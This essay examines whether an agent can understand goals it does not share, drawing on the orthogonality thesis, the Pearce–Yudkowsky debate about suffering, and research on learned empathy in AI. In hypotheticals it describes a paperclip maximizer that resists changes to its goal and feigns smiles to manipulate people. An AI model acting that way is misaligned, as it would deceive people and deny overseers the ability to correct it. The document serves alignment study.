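# Can an agent understand the appeal of goals it does not share?

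## What does it mean to understand the appeal of a goal?

To understand the appeal of a goal is to grasp what its holder finds attractive in it. The phrase covers several abilities that people usually have together but can have separately. For example, someone may predict every move a stamp collector makes and still have no idea what anyone sees in stamps. Philosophers have long argued about such cases, often thinking of historians and anthropologists, who try to make sense of people with other values. Writers on artificial intelligence have since considered machines that might model human beings very well while wanting nothing that human beings want. They disagree about whether such a machine could fully understand happiness or suffering and remain indifferent to both.

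### Goals and intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses its actions in pursuit of goals. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. The same activity can be a terminal goal for one person and an instrumental goal for another. *Orthogonality*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a woman who learns carpentry because she needs a table and a neighbour who learns it because he enjoys it. They would look the same while sawing planks, but if each were offered a free table, only the woman would stop.

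The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the debate much of its vocabulary, calls terminal goals "final goals". In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. Everyday usage is looser, and people hesitate to call someone intelligent who devotes great ingenuity to something pointless. Bostrom's definition deliberately leaves out whether a goal is worthwhile. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Such a man would book every painful operation for a Tuesday and prefer agony then to a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still plan impeccably and so be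 intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Using this definition of intelligence, Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and ultimate aims are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." If capability and ultimate aims were the two axes of a graph, more or less every point would represent a possible agent, according to the thesis. The "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very dim system might lack the memory to hold a complicated set of goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal.

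The Alignment Forum's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, uses a story about aliens to distinguish the weak and strong forms of the thesis. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many. The weak form is that some possible agent would make paperclips unpaid, because it wants paperclips. The strong form is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and could do the job at least as well as the people working for the money.

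The paperclip maximizer is an imagined, very capable agent whose only terminal goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. Yudkowsky first mentioned it on a mailing list, according to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a superintelligence of this kind that turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories, and that resists any attempt to change its goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an AI whose makers gave it some other goal but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one, whereas many readers had thought the example was about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. The later name "squiggle maximizer" goes with this correction.

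In that paper, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. A paperclip maximizer that is superintelligent in this sense would therefore be socially skilled. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a comparable machine that wants only tiny titanium cubes, yet can predict exactly what a person will find funny and ace a written exam on ethics. Whether that amounts to understanding the appeal of a joke, or of kindness, depends on which of several abilities "understanding" refers to.

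### The pianist and the man who does not enjoy music

Ines plays the piano for two hours every morning. Nobody pays her, she gives no concerts, and she does not much care whether anyone admires her playing. She wants to play for its own sake, so playing is a terminal goal for her. Walter, who lives with her, gets no pleasure from music. Psychologists have studied people like him. His hearing is normal, he can tell a waltz from a march, and he recognises most of her pieces within a few bars.

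Walter might still have a lot of *predictive understanding*, which is the ability to predict what the holder of a goal will do and say, and to explain what in her makeup causes this. He knows that Ines will be short-tempered by the third day of a holiday without a keyboard, and which of two new recordings she will switch off halfway. If he reads enough psychology, he can also explain why certain chord changes make her shiver. He may choose better birthday presents for her than her musical friends do, and he could pass for a music lover at a party by saying what Ines would say about a sonata.

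This resembles a mechanic's understanding of an engine. The philosopher Stephen Grimm calls it a grasp of structure, which means seeing how the elements of a system depend on one another, and so how changing one would affect the rest. Morales-Carbonell (2021) sets out and criticises this account in *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves*. Such understanding can extend to words of praise and blame. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni imagined a creature without emotions who has learned, by watching people's responses, to call the right films terrifying and the right actions brave. In *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, Blaiklock (2023) has doubts about how the creature could have learned this, but grants it for the sake of argument and credits her with a "theoretical understanding" of the words.

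Walter could have all of this and still not know what the slow movement is like for Ines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a similar case, in which a psychologist correctly maps every connection among Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. A long line of thinkers, from Giambattista Vico to R. G. Collingwood, would say that the psychologist still doesn't understand how the world looked to Lincoln.

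*Experiential understanding* is feeling, in oneself or in a part of oneself, what the goal's object makes its holder feel. Suppose a fever or a new medicine makes Walter feel what Ines feels when she hears the slow movement. He now knows something about her mornings that observation had not taught him, and he can tell when her descriptions of the feeling fall short. He might also partly understand it without the fever or medicine. If he loves swimming in cold lakes, he can try to imagine taking that kind of delight in sounds. Blaiklock argues that imagination can sometimes stand in for first-hand emotion in this way, if the person has felt other emotions to build on. Walter can therefore try this, but the emotionless creature cannot, because it has never felt any emotion.

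Someone can experience a feeling without being able to predict it well. Ines has had the feeling all her life, yet she may well forecast her own moods worse than Walter does. Mid-twentieth-century positivist critics of Collingwood's kind of history argued similarly that a person can live through a series of events without being able to explain any of them, so reliving someone else's experiences in imagination does not automatically explain them either.

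The feeling also doesn't settle whether its object is worth pursuing. When the fever passes, Walter may think of the experience as being like the glow that follows two glasses of wine. It was pleasant, but he still cannot see why anyone would arrange her life around it. Similarly, a former smoker can strongly crave a cigarette while seeing nothing good in smoking.

At this point Walter lacks *appreciation*, which means seeing the object of a goal as worth wanting, as its holder sees it. Grimm gives the example of a man who collects saucers of mud. An observer could imagine himself in the collector's place and predict what the collector will do next, yet remain perplexed by the project. The observer knows that the man wants mud and what follows from his wanting it, but cannot see what would be good about having it.

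If Walter did appreciate piano playing, it would show in situations where forecasts are no use. When his brother calls Ines's mornings a waste of time, he could disagree for his own reasons instead of only reporting, as before, what Ines would reply. If she broke her wrist, he would think she had lost something good, besides expecting a bad month at home. Appreciating music also takes more than trusting others that it is valuable. Many people accept that a poet they cannot read in the original is great because those who can read him agree that he is. They believe the poems are valuable without seeing what is valuable in them, and Walter could easily believe the same of Schubert's music.

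Even appreciation might not get Walter off the sofa. *Being moved* is having at least some inclination to act for the goal. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose discussion Blaiklock quotes, says that he regards folk dancing, bird-watching and the study of Bulgarian history as valuable activities but values none of them himself. On his account, a person who values something believes it to be good, is liable to a range of emotions about it, experiences those emotions as appropriate, and treats facts about it as reasons for doing things. The prospect of a rare bird excites a bird-watcher but not Scheffler, though he sincerely thinks bird-watching is worthwhile. His belief may or may not amount to seeing bird-watching as bird-watchers see it, but his case shows how Walter could think well of the piano without wanting to play it.

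It would be hard to tell whether the music moves Walter, because he already does so much for it. He pays the tuner, keeps the room from drying out, and once drove three hours to collect a score. He does all of this for Ines. Her happiness is his terminal goal, and the piano is instrumental to it. A better test would be whether he still cares about the piano if she loses interest and takes up pottery. The music moved him if he has even a faint inclination to keep the piano playable and play it himself, but not if he lets it go out of tune without caring. Even with that inclination, he might not share her goal. An agent shares a goal if it holds it as a terminal goal of its own, and an inclination that loses out to every other use of an evening hardly counts as one.

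### Which steps are in dispute

Walter's case makes the four abilities look separable. Several philosophers think that at least two of them are closer than they look.

One dispute is whether an agent can predict a feeling without having some of it. Karsten Stueber holds that we can understand how another person's considerations can be reasons for acting only by re-enacting them in our own minds, while quarantining the states we do not share. If predicting a feeling accurately required something similar, a good enough predictor would have a little of that feeling. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the opposite view of humour, holding that an alien could learn to calculate which jokes people find funny without reproducing the delight people take in them.

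The line between prediction and appreciation is also contested. Grimm thinks that seeing a goal as worth wanting takes a different mental attitude from grasping how someone's mind works. Morales-Carbonell doubts this. He thinks that judging something desirable is largely judging that one could desire it oneself in a suitable situation, and that people learn what they could desire much as they learn what others could, from past behaviour, similar people and imagined scenarios. Appreciating a goal would then still depend largely on knowing how minds work. As an exception, he allows that someone who imagines himself deeply enough into another's position may really desire what the other desires, but without acting on it, because the desire is combined only with imagined beliefs. Walter, imagining himself at the keyboard, would then really want to play but would stay seated.

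Moral philosophers disagree most sharply about whether appreciating a goal involves being moved by it. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging something good or right entails being moved by it to some degree. An internalist would suspect that Scheffler's good opinion of bird-watching either moves him a little or is not quite sincere. The Alignment Forum entry describes the much stronger view that knowledge of what is right must motivate any being that understands it. Anyone who holds this view and accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible has to explain why the machine is indifferent to what is right. One way is to deny that it "truly understands" what is right, even though it predicts with extreme accuracy everything people will say and think on the subject.

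Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis could hold even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them. His reason is that an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. A paperclip maximizer like this would be superintelligent by his definition, but it would fail to understand something about goodness.

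## Would an agent that fully understood suffering have to care about it?

In 2013 the philosopher David Pearce and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an agent that fully understood suffering would have to care about it. They did so in the comments on a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky founded. The post, *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, introduces the theory of rational choice, and one of its examples involves a woman named Jane choosing a burger. Pearce, who is best known for arguing that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering, objected that Jane was irrational because she let her weak preference for beef outweigh the cow's much stronger preference to stay unharmed. Other readers answered that "rationality" on LessWrong meant believing true things and getting what one wants, and that neither settles what anyone should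 want. Yudkowsky then brought in the paperclip maximizer, which would know perfectly well that it was making people unhappy but would not care. Pearce doubted that such a machine could really know what unhappiness was.

### Pearce's argument

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, had already given a fuller version of the view he defended in the thread. He doesn't number his steps, but the argument comes to roughly this:

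1. A superintelligence cannot be ignorant of a fundamental feature of the natural world.
2. How agony and bliss feel to those who have them is such a feature.
3. An agent knows how agony feels only if it, or some part of it, has felt agony.
4. Whoever feels agony is disturbed by it and moved to make it stop.
5. Agony matters just as much when it is somebody else's, and an agent that sees the world accurately will weigh it accordingly.
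6. So a superintelligence would try to end agony everywhere, and would give up any goal that required causing it.

Pearce supports premises 1 and 2 by assuming, provisionally, that mental states are identical with physical states. On that assumption, what agony feels like is as objective a fact as the mass of an electron, so an agent with no access to it has incomplete scientific knowledge. He calls an agent without such gaps a "full-spectrum superintelligence", which would know how minds work and how it feels to have each of them.

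He uses blindness to argue for premise 3, that knowing a feeling requires having it. He imagines a tribe of excellent reasoners who have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and afterward he is convinced that something tremendously important has happened to him. Sighted people know that he is right about the importance of vision, but he sounds psychotic to his own tribe, and no amount of logic would let them understand what he experienced.

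Pearce's view gets most of its force from premise 4. He doubts that anyone could make sense of the sentence "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter". Someone whose hand is in a fire doesn't need a moral theory to pull it out, because the experience already includes the sense that it ought to stop. Pearce suggests that a full-spectrum superintelligence might do something similar for every suffering creature it could reach.

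Premise 5 extends the argument from one's own pain to everyone's. Pearce thinks that each creature's impression of being at the centre of the world is an illusion, which natural selection favoured and a better-informed mind would correct. His model for the corrected mind is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which a person who sees someone else get hurt feels pain too. He says such a person can't wantonly hurt others.

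Pearce accepts that a powerful machine might not be kind. He believes that digital computers are not conscious, and he allows that one of them might turn the world into matter engineered for bliss, or for misery, with no insight into the significance of either. A paperclip maximizer without such insight did not surprise him, but he objected to Yudkowsky's apparent suggestion that one could understand what people feel and still go on making paperclips.

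### The parity reply

In the thread, Pearce wrote that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture "simply hasn't understood it". A commenter replied that, similarly, anyone who doesn't want to maximize paperclips hasn't understood "the ineffable appeal of paperclipping".

The reply applies Pearce's reasoning to paperclips. Suppose paperclips felt as wonderful to some creature as bliss does to humans. If fully understanding a feeling means taking on the goal that comes with it, then anyone who fully understood this creature would start making paperclips. Pearce presumably would not. He could say that he is missing something about paperclips, but then he has the same kind of gap in understanding that he attributed to the machine. Or he could say that an agent can understand a feeling without taking on its goal, in which case the machine can do so too.

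Another commenter objected that a paperclip maximizer need not feel anything about paperclips. That is true of the standard paperclip maximizer, as Yudkowsky himself describes it, but the parity reply requires only that one with such feelings be possible. One reader suggested obsessive-compulsive disorder as a close human case.

Pearce's best answer is to deny that valuing paperclips is on a par with caring about agony and bliss. He describes how one might produce a human being who adored paperclips, using electrodes in the brain's reward and punishment centres, conditioning and indoctrination. This person would see paperclips as supremely valuable in themselves. But if a doctor gave him drugs that block dopamine and the brain's own opioids, the paperclips would seem like bits of wire again. Their value had come from pleasure that had become attached to an arbitrary object. Agony and bliss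 have no such object to be detached from. Pearce asked, "Without hedonic tone, how can anything matter at all?" Hedonic tone is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, and on this view it is the only known source of felt value.

This is plausible as an account of human beings, and it weakens the parity reply, since nobody can produce the feeling of "clippiness" for inspection. But Pearce's own view makes it hard for him to rule the feeling out. He insists in his essay that the vast majority of possible kinds of experience remain unexplored, and that people are as ignorant of them as the blind tribe is of colour. In the thread, he tried to imagine how a mind that had both pleasure and some independent feeling of clippiness would choose between them, and admitted that he was floundering.

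Pearce's answer also doesn't apply to the machine that Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter called Sarokrae pointed out that Pearce's enthusiast wants paperclips because of the pleasure, so rewiring the electrodes would change what he wanted. A paperclip maximizer wants paperclips for their own sake, and would take an interest in pleasure only as a way to get more of them.

### Knowing everything and feeling nothing

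Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer predicts what would follow from each available action and picks the action with the most expected paperclips. In the thread under *Decision Theory FAQ*, he says it would be a superintelligence because it is good at predicting how many paperclips an action would lead to, searching for plans that would lead to unusually many, and working out which possible minds would be good at all of this, so that it can improve itself. Each ability consists in answering factual questions correctly, and connecting the answers to something that can act is enough to create the machine. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who calls the machine impossible has to say that a superintelligence would be unable to answer those questions.

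Such a machine would treat suffering as one more thing to predict. It could model a philosopher who wants to be happy, work out how strongly he wants it, and predict what he will write about how happiness defies description. Yudkowsky counts something as knowledge if it narrows down which of the possible worlds is the actual one. By that standard, the machine has nothing left to learn about happiness, because it can already predict everything happy people will do. He grants that one could define "knowledge" so that the machine lacks some simply because it has never been happy. But by the same definition, Pearce doesn't know what it is like to be a sentient paperclip maximizer, because if he did, he would be compelled to make paperclips.

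Pearce considered this a thin notion of understanding. He wrote that understanding a bat requires knowing what echolocation is like for the bat, and that an agent without this knowledge does not understand bat minds, whatever it can predict about them. Yudkowsky was describing predictive understanding and Pearce experiential understanding, in the terms used for Walter and the piano. One reader told a defender of Pearce's side that the disagreement was only about the word "understanding".

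Part of the dispute was about words, but Pearce also argues that an agent without feelings would be bad at predicting agents that have them, and no choice of words can settle that. He says that working out a person's behaviour from atoms and molecules would take longer than the age of the universe, so a predictor needs shortcuts, and the shortcut people use is to simulate one another's point of view. Yudkowsky replied that a modeller could break a mind into pieces, model the pieces and simplify. Neither offered decisive evidence. Pearce himself says his argument isn't conclusive, and he recommends agnosticism about whether machines without consciousness will ever match people at working out what others think and feel.

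A machine that felt the suffering it modeled might still not act on it. A commenter called Kawoomba argued that a sufficiently accurate model of a person in pain would itself be in pain, so part of a paperclip maximizer with such a model would suffer. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely, but it is disputed. Another commenter pointed out that the machine would still act as if it didn't care unless the suffering part influenced its planning or motor outputs.

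### Why happiness seems compelling

Yudkowsky once held a view like Pearce's and says he gave it up in 2003. He thinks the view is so tempting because of how the brain represents itself. A brain contains instructions that make it pursue certain states. Its picture of itself includes a sign for those instructions but not how they work, just as a dashboard light can indicate that the engine is hot without showing the engine. A person who looks inward therefore finds only that happiness is to be pursued, and takes this to be a property of happiness.

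Now suppose he imagines another mind that knows what happiness is. He can only use his own brain to do this. If he puts his own sign for happiness into the imagined mind, that mind is compelled to want happiness, as he is. If he leaves the sign out, the imagined mind doesn't seem to know happiness at all. In both cases, knowing happiness and wanting it would seem to him to go together, even if other minds worked quite differently.

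This explanation removes much of the support for premise 4, because Pearce's main evidence for it is how agony and bliss seem to those who feel them. The premise could still be true, since a belief can have a deflating explanation and be true anyway. But if a feeling of happiness is an instruction seen from the inside, then a mind in which that feeling functions normally is motivated by it. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that to fully have another agent's feelings, the machine would have to rebuild itself to obey that agent's instructions. He and Pearce are therefore closer on premise 4 than the tone of the thread suggests. They disagree mainly about premise 3, that knowing a feeling requires having it, because Yudkowsky thinks an agent can know everything about an instruction without carrying it out.

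### Can a feeling be separated from its pull?

One commenter drew two better questions from the dispute, neither of them about morality. The first is how closely the character of joy or suffering is tied to the behaviour it produces. The second is whether knowing a mind completely requires having its feelings.

On the question about behaviour, the commenter cited the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1980 described a man with "mad pain". This man's pain feels like anyone else's, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He never groans, and he has no wish to be rid of it. If such a man is possible, premise 4 is false. Many philosophers would answer that what he has isn't pain, and the commenter thought this answer gave Pearce some support.

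Lewis's own answer lies in between. He held that the madman is in pain because he is in the state that, in human beings generally, comes from injuries and makes people want it to end. On this account madmen must be exceptions, because if everyone were like them, the state would not generally have that cause and effect and so would not be pain. It is not obvious how the account applies to a machine that belongs to no population. Whether its inner copy of someone's agony counts as agony would depend on whether we group the machine with the people it copies.

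Philosophers of pain also disagree about whether the hurting explains the motivation or the other way round. In *Painful Reasons*, O'Sullivan and Schroer argue against functionalism, the view that a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes. They think pain has its effects because it hurts. This is a problem for anyone who explains the awfulness of pain as an avoidance instruction experienced from the inside. But they also reject the theory that the hurting is a raw felt quality, because it does not capture how pain makes sense of what people then want and do. Pearce needs the felt quality to supply a reason as well as a sensation, and he says nobody understands how it does so. O'Sullivan and Schroer favour a third view, that the unpleasantness of pain lies in what the pain represents.

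Pearce himself brought up the strongest scientific evidence that feeling and motivation can occur separately. He asked Yudkowsky whether a mind without motivation could be blissfully happy, and mentioned heroin, which is supposed to give people bliss without desire. He added that drugs acting on opioid receptors in a few small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain can produce pleasure while dopamine is inactive, and that raising dopamine while blocking the opioids can produce desire without pleasure.

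The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call the two components "liking" and "wanting". In experiments that began in the 1980s, they and their colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the reward systems of rats. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved in front of it. But when an experimenter put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. Wanting can also occur without liking. In 2020 Berridge's group reported that rats repeatedly returned to a rod that shocked them if a laser activated a particular circuit in the amygdala whenever they touched it. Liking and wanting may be less separate in people. Laura Ferreri and colleagues found in 2019 that a drug that raises dopamine increased the pleasure volunteers took in music, and that a drug that blocks it reduced that pleasure.

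Pearce had raised the subject as a difficulty for Yudkowsky, because if happiness is only motivation seen from the inside, bliss without motivation should be impossible. Yudkowsky said he was near the limit of what he could answer confidently. He replied that the thought of heroin makes users want it again later, even if they want nothing while the drug lasts. He added that a being with no desires might not be happy at all. In his view, people who picture such a being unknowingly imagine it with their own desires, so they mistake its state for one they would enjoy.

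But the evidence is at least as much of a problem for Pearce. He had suggested that a paperclip maximizer that stumbled on bliss might trade all its paperclips for more of it. If bliss can occur in a brain without moving it to do anything, the machine might find bliss and keep its plans. His case is stronger for agony, which he mostly argued from, because what holds for pleasure need not hold for pain. Other commenters challenged him there too, with examples of mild pain. One said that the needle at a blood donation clinic hurt but did not disturb him. Pearce replied that even masochists are after the opioids their brains release, and that nobody enjoys being waterboarded.

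If that is right, severe pain may always motivate whoever feels it, but it would still have to compete with everything else the agent wants. The same blood donor suggested that a machine might value paperclips a million times more than pleasure, so pain would hardly affect what it did. Pearce had claimed earlier in the thread that even a paperclip maximizer would stop if unbearable agony consumed it. An animal probably would stop, because extreme pain leaves it unable to think about anything else. Whether a different kind of mind would stop also depends on how that mind divides control among its parts.

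### What each side has to defend

Pearce needs all his premises to be true, because his conclusion covers every agent that knows enough. Yudkowsky claims only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, so one false premise is enough for him. He can argue that an agent could know everything about agony without feeling it, contrary to premise 3. The commenter who separated the questions thought this might be so even if feelings are real and always motivating, since a mind might represent a feeling without having it, or use one feeling to model another. Yudkowsky can also argue that an agent could feel agony in some part of itself and keep that part from controlling what it does. Building either kind of agent would refute Pearce, even if philosophers still disagreed about what pain is.

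The argument about Jane and the cow concerned premise 5, that an accurate mind gives everyone's agony equal weight. This premise is probably the weakest. Pearce himself warns that even if every individual seeks happiness, it doesn't follow that every individual seeks happiness for all. He relies on impartial knowledge to get from the first claim to the second. But an agent can know that the cow's pain is exactly as real as its own, and be right about where that pain is and how bad it is, and still care only about its own. Mirror-touch synaesthesia doesn't justify the step either. An agent that felt the pain of others and wanted only to be free of pain could help them, but it could also look away or switch the mirroring off. It would have empathy, since it enters a state like theirs, without having sympathy, since it doesn't care how they fare. Pearce could say that it stops understanding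 them once the mirroring is off, but it would still have understood them fully when it chose to switch it off.

Towards the end, Pearce proposed treating biological minds, which have pleasure and pain, separately from hypothetical paperclip maximizers. He conceded that if a superintelligent paperclip maximizer was feasible at all, the orthogonality thesis was most likely true of it, though he still struggled with the idea. He continued to think that rational biological agents would tend to phase out suffering, but he granted that a greater capacity to take other people's perspectives did not guarantee that they would act accordingly.

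### The amoralist

Pearce claims that feelings move an agent, whether or not it makes a moral judgement. A mouse in agony makes none, and it still tries to get away. His view is easily confused with motivational internalism, and Yudkowsky did discuss it under the heading of moral realism, but internalists hold that sincere judgements about what is good or right move an agent. Internalism also leaves open who will make which judgements. Unlike Pearce, an internalist can suppose that a superintelligence knows every fact about pain and never judges that causing it is wrong.

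The standard test case for internalism is the amoralist, an imagined person who agrees that breaking promises is wrong and uses the word "wrong" as competently as anyone else, but doesn't care. Philosophers such as David Brink think such a person is conceivable and conclude that internalism is false. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist doesn't really judge anything to be wrong. R. M. Hare said that such people use moral words in inverted commas, so that by "wrong" they mean "what other people call wrong". Michael Smith compared the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who applies colour words correctly with the help of a machine that lets her feel differences in colour through her skin. People who agree about everything she can do may still disagree about whether she has the concept of red.

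Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer would be a thorough amoralist. A commenter under *Decision Theory FAQ* argued that it might even understand that inflicting suffering is wrong, but that this would no more stop it than painting "suffering is wrong" on a rock would stop the rock from hitting someone's head. An internalist would have to say that the machine understands "wrong" only in inverted commas, as a word for what other people condemn. She could say this and still predict the same behaviour, so internalism alone gives no reason to expect the machine to avoid harming people.

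Yudkowsky still holds that happiness really is important and that moral beliefs are true or false. In his view, the word "important" refers to a particular standard, which the machine could apply correctly without having any interest in the result. It would instead choose by how many paperclips there are.

The amoralist is not a counterexample to Pearce's argument, because he still pulls his own hand out of the fire. Refuting premise 4 would require someone like Lewis's madman, who feels the burn and is content to leave his hand where it is. Satisfying internalism would not make an agent kinder, either. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* points out that a paperclip maximizer could be moralistic about paperclips. It might sincerely judge that everyone ought to make them, and always act on that judgement.

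## Can a mind model a feeling without having it?

Pearce's argument depends on the premise that an agent knows how agony feels only if it, or some part of it, has felt agony. Whether a mind must meet this condition to understand others depends on how it understands them. It might use its own feelings as a guide to theirs, or it might treat others as mechanisms and never feel anything.

### Empathy and explicit modelling

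Suppose Nadia wants to know how her colleague Tom will react when somebody else gets the job he applied for. She can imagine that she has wanted the job for years and has just opened the rejection email. She notices that she feels embarrassed and then angry. She corrects for the differences she knows about, such as Tom's slower temper, and predicts that he will be quiet at lunch and write a bitter message in the evening. This is empathy, and it requires no theory of disappointment, because her own brain produces some disappointment and she observes what it leads to.

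She could also study Tom as an engineer studies a boiler, without feeling anything. She would list what affects him, the states it puts him in and what he does in each state, check the list against his past behaviour, and use it to predict what he will do next.

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky explains why people predict others by using their own brains as models. A brain is too complicated for anyone to work out a theory of one from scratch in a lifetime, but everyone has a brain very similar to the one they want to predict. He treats sympathy as a further step, in which people smile when someone else smiles and hurt when someone else hurts. He suggests that sympathy evolved because brains already mirrored one another. An animal that winces when its relatives and allies wince will help them in many situations, even if it has no concept of what they want.

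Yudkowsky thinks an AI would not need to share a person's feelings to model them. A human brain cannot use its visual cortex for hearing when the lights are off, but a program can move computing power from one job to another. An AI could therefore build a separate model of a person, using different algorithms if they worked better, and keep the model's contents apart from its own state. A paperclip maximizer that had to bargain with people would learn which treatment made them cooperate. It might display a smile when it made paperclips, if that helped it manipulate people. Yudkowsky compares its attitude toward people to the attitude a person might have toward a machine with levers, some of which produce coins while others might fire a bullet.

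This is a good argument that prediction doesn't require sympathy, but a real AI might not keep its models so separate. Yudkowsky was thinking of software whose structure its designers choose, whereas training determines the internal divisions of a neural network. Training may well lead a network to use the same machinery for its own states and for modeling other people's, if that is more efficient. It would then matter whether using one's own feelings to understand others tends to make one care about them.

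### Caring by accident

Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and machine learning, thinks it does. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge (2023) considers an animal or machine that has to learn what is good for it. It has a world model, which represents each situation as a point in an abstract space, with similar situations close together. It also has a reward model, which estimates how rewarding the situation at each point would be. The learner needs these estimates because it will never experience most situations, and it has to evaluate imagined ones when it plans.

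A small example shows how this could lead to caring. Suppose the world model describes situations with two numbers. *Burn* runs from 0 for an unhurt hand to 1 for a badly burned one. *Whose* is 0 for the learner's own hand and 0.2 for anyone else's. The gap is small because a burned hand is much the same whoever it belongs to. Millidge points out that a world model with entirely separate concepts for self and others would need about twice the storage and data.

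The learner has burned its own hand, which gave a reward of −10, and has gone about unhurt, which gave 0. The simplest reward model that fits these experiences is:

predicted reward = −10 × *burn*

*Whose* has been 0 every time, so the learner has had no reason to take it into account. When it now sees someone else burn a hand, which is the point (1, 0.2), it again predicts a reward of −10. If the learner uses the same reward model for planning, it will avoid burning other people's hands just as it avoids burning its own, even though it was built to be entirely selfish.

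Millidge cites evidence that rats will refuse to pull a lever that gives them food if it also gives another rat a painful shock. People empathise more with members of their own group, and more with species closely related to humans, as one would expect if empathy depended on distance in the space. But natural selection could have produced the same pattern by favouring animals that helped their relatives, as Yudkowsky suggests, so these findings are consistent with both explanations.

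Millidge thinks an agent could be intelligent without coming to care in this way. He contrasts his learner with AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a rational agent, which can look up how good a situation is and never has to guess. He expects AIXI to have a sophisticated understanding of other minds but no empathy. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about the pure maximizer, but thinks real AI systems may be more like mammals.

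### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's social instincts, thinks experience would soon correct Millidge's learner. In the example, each time someone else burns a hand, the learner predicts −10 and receives 0. The learning algorithm will adjust the reward model to reduce this error, and might arrive at:

predicted reward = −10 × *burn* × (1 − 5 × *whose*)

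This still gives −10 for the learner's own burned hand, but 0 for anyone else's. The two points are as close together as before. Their closeness affected what the learner guessed when it had no evidence, but it can't stop the learner from treating them differently once it has some.

Byrnes (2024) argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that a mind can model someone else's pleasure without sharing it. Tofu and feta look alike, and one can pick up either with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also similar in some ways, but only eating it involves chewing and ends with a full stomach, so any competent world model has to separate the two. Byrnes allows that a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he expects the mistake to last less than five minutes.

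Adults do care about one another, and Byrnes thinks this needs a special explanation. His guess is that the brain can detect when a thought is a simulation of somebody else and then withhold the error signal that would otherwise train people out of caring. Millidge, replying to another commenter on his own post, agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. He presents it as a starting point that evolution has built on and that AI designers might build on too. He and Byrnes disagree about why people who see a lot of suffering grow used to it. Millidge thinks it is partly because their reward models are being corrected. Byrnes thinks they mostly learn to direct their attention elsewhere, because empathy with a sufferer is unpleasant.

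I find Byrnes's argument convincing for a learner that goes on learning and gains nothing from other people's welfare.

 

The argument is weaker where either condition fails. One reader of Byrnes's post described a social species whose young cannot survive alone. For them, another animal's wellbeing does predict their own, so the reward model makes no mistake that experience could correct. Byrnes replied that the effect should vanish when the animal grows up. He compared this to driving, which was forbidden and dangerous throughout his childhood but which he did without a second thought once he was old enough. An AI might also keep its initial mistake if its reward model stopped learning before it had seen enough of others' pains and pleasures.

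Even a lasting mistake might not make the learner kind. Another reader pointed out that the learner could respond to someone else's love of chocolate by coming to believe that it is good for the learner to eat chocolate. If chocolate were scarce, the two would then compete for it. Byrnes also distinguishes caring from what he calls "empathetic simulation", which can serve any motive. He imagines that a woman named Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. The thought pleases him because he believes that the burn hurts her.

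### Shared representations in neural networks

Some researchers have looked for an overlap between self and other inside artificial networks. In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) searched very small networks for something like mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it. The networks learned a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross a scrolling landscape. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character that runs out is stuck until it catches a fly or the other gives it some energy. The landscape scrolls only if both keep moving, so Frog cannot get far while Toad is stuck.

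In each state of the game, the network chose whether Frog should hop, jump for a fly, leap five spaces or help Toad. It learned from about six million game states, each of which a simple program had labelled with approximately the best move. Wyrick then measured how much each artificial neuron's average activity rose when Frog was in distress, and how much it rose when Toad was. The smaller of the two rises was the neuron's mirror score, so only neurons that responded to both characters scored well.

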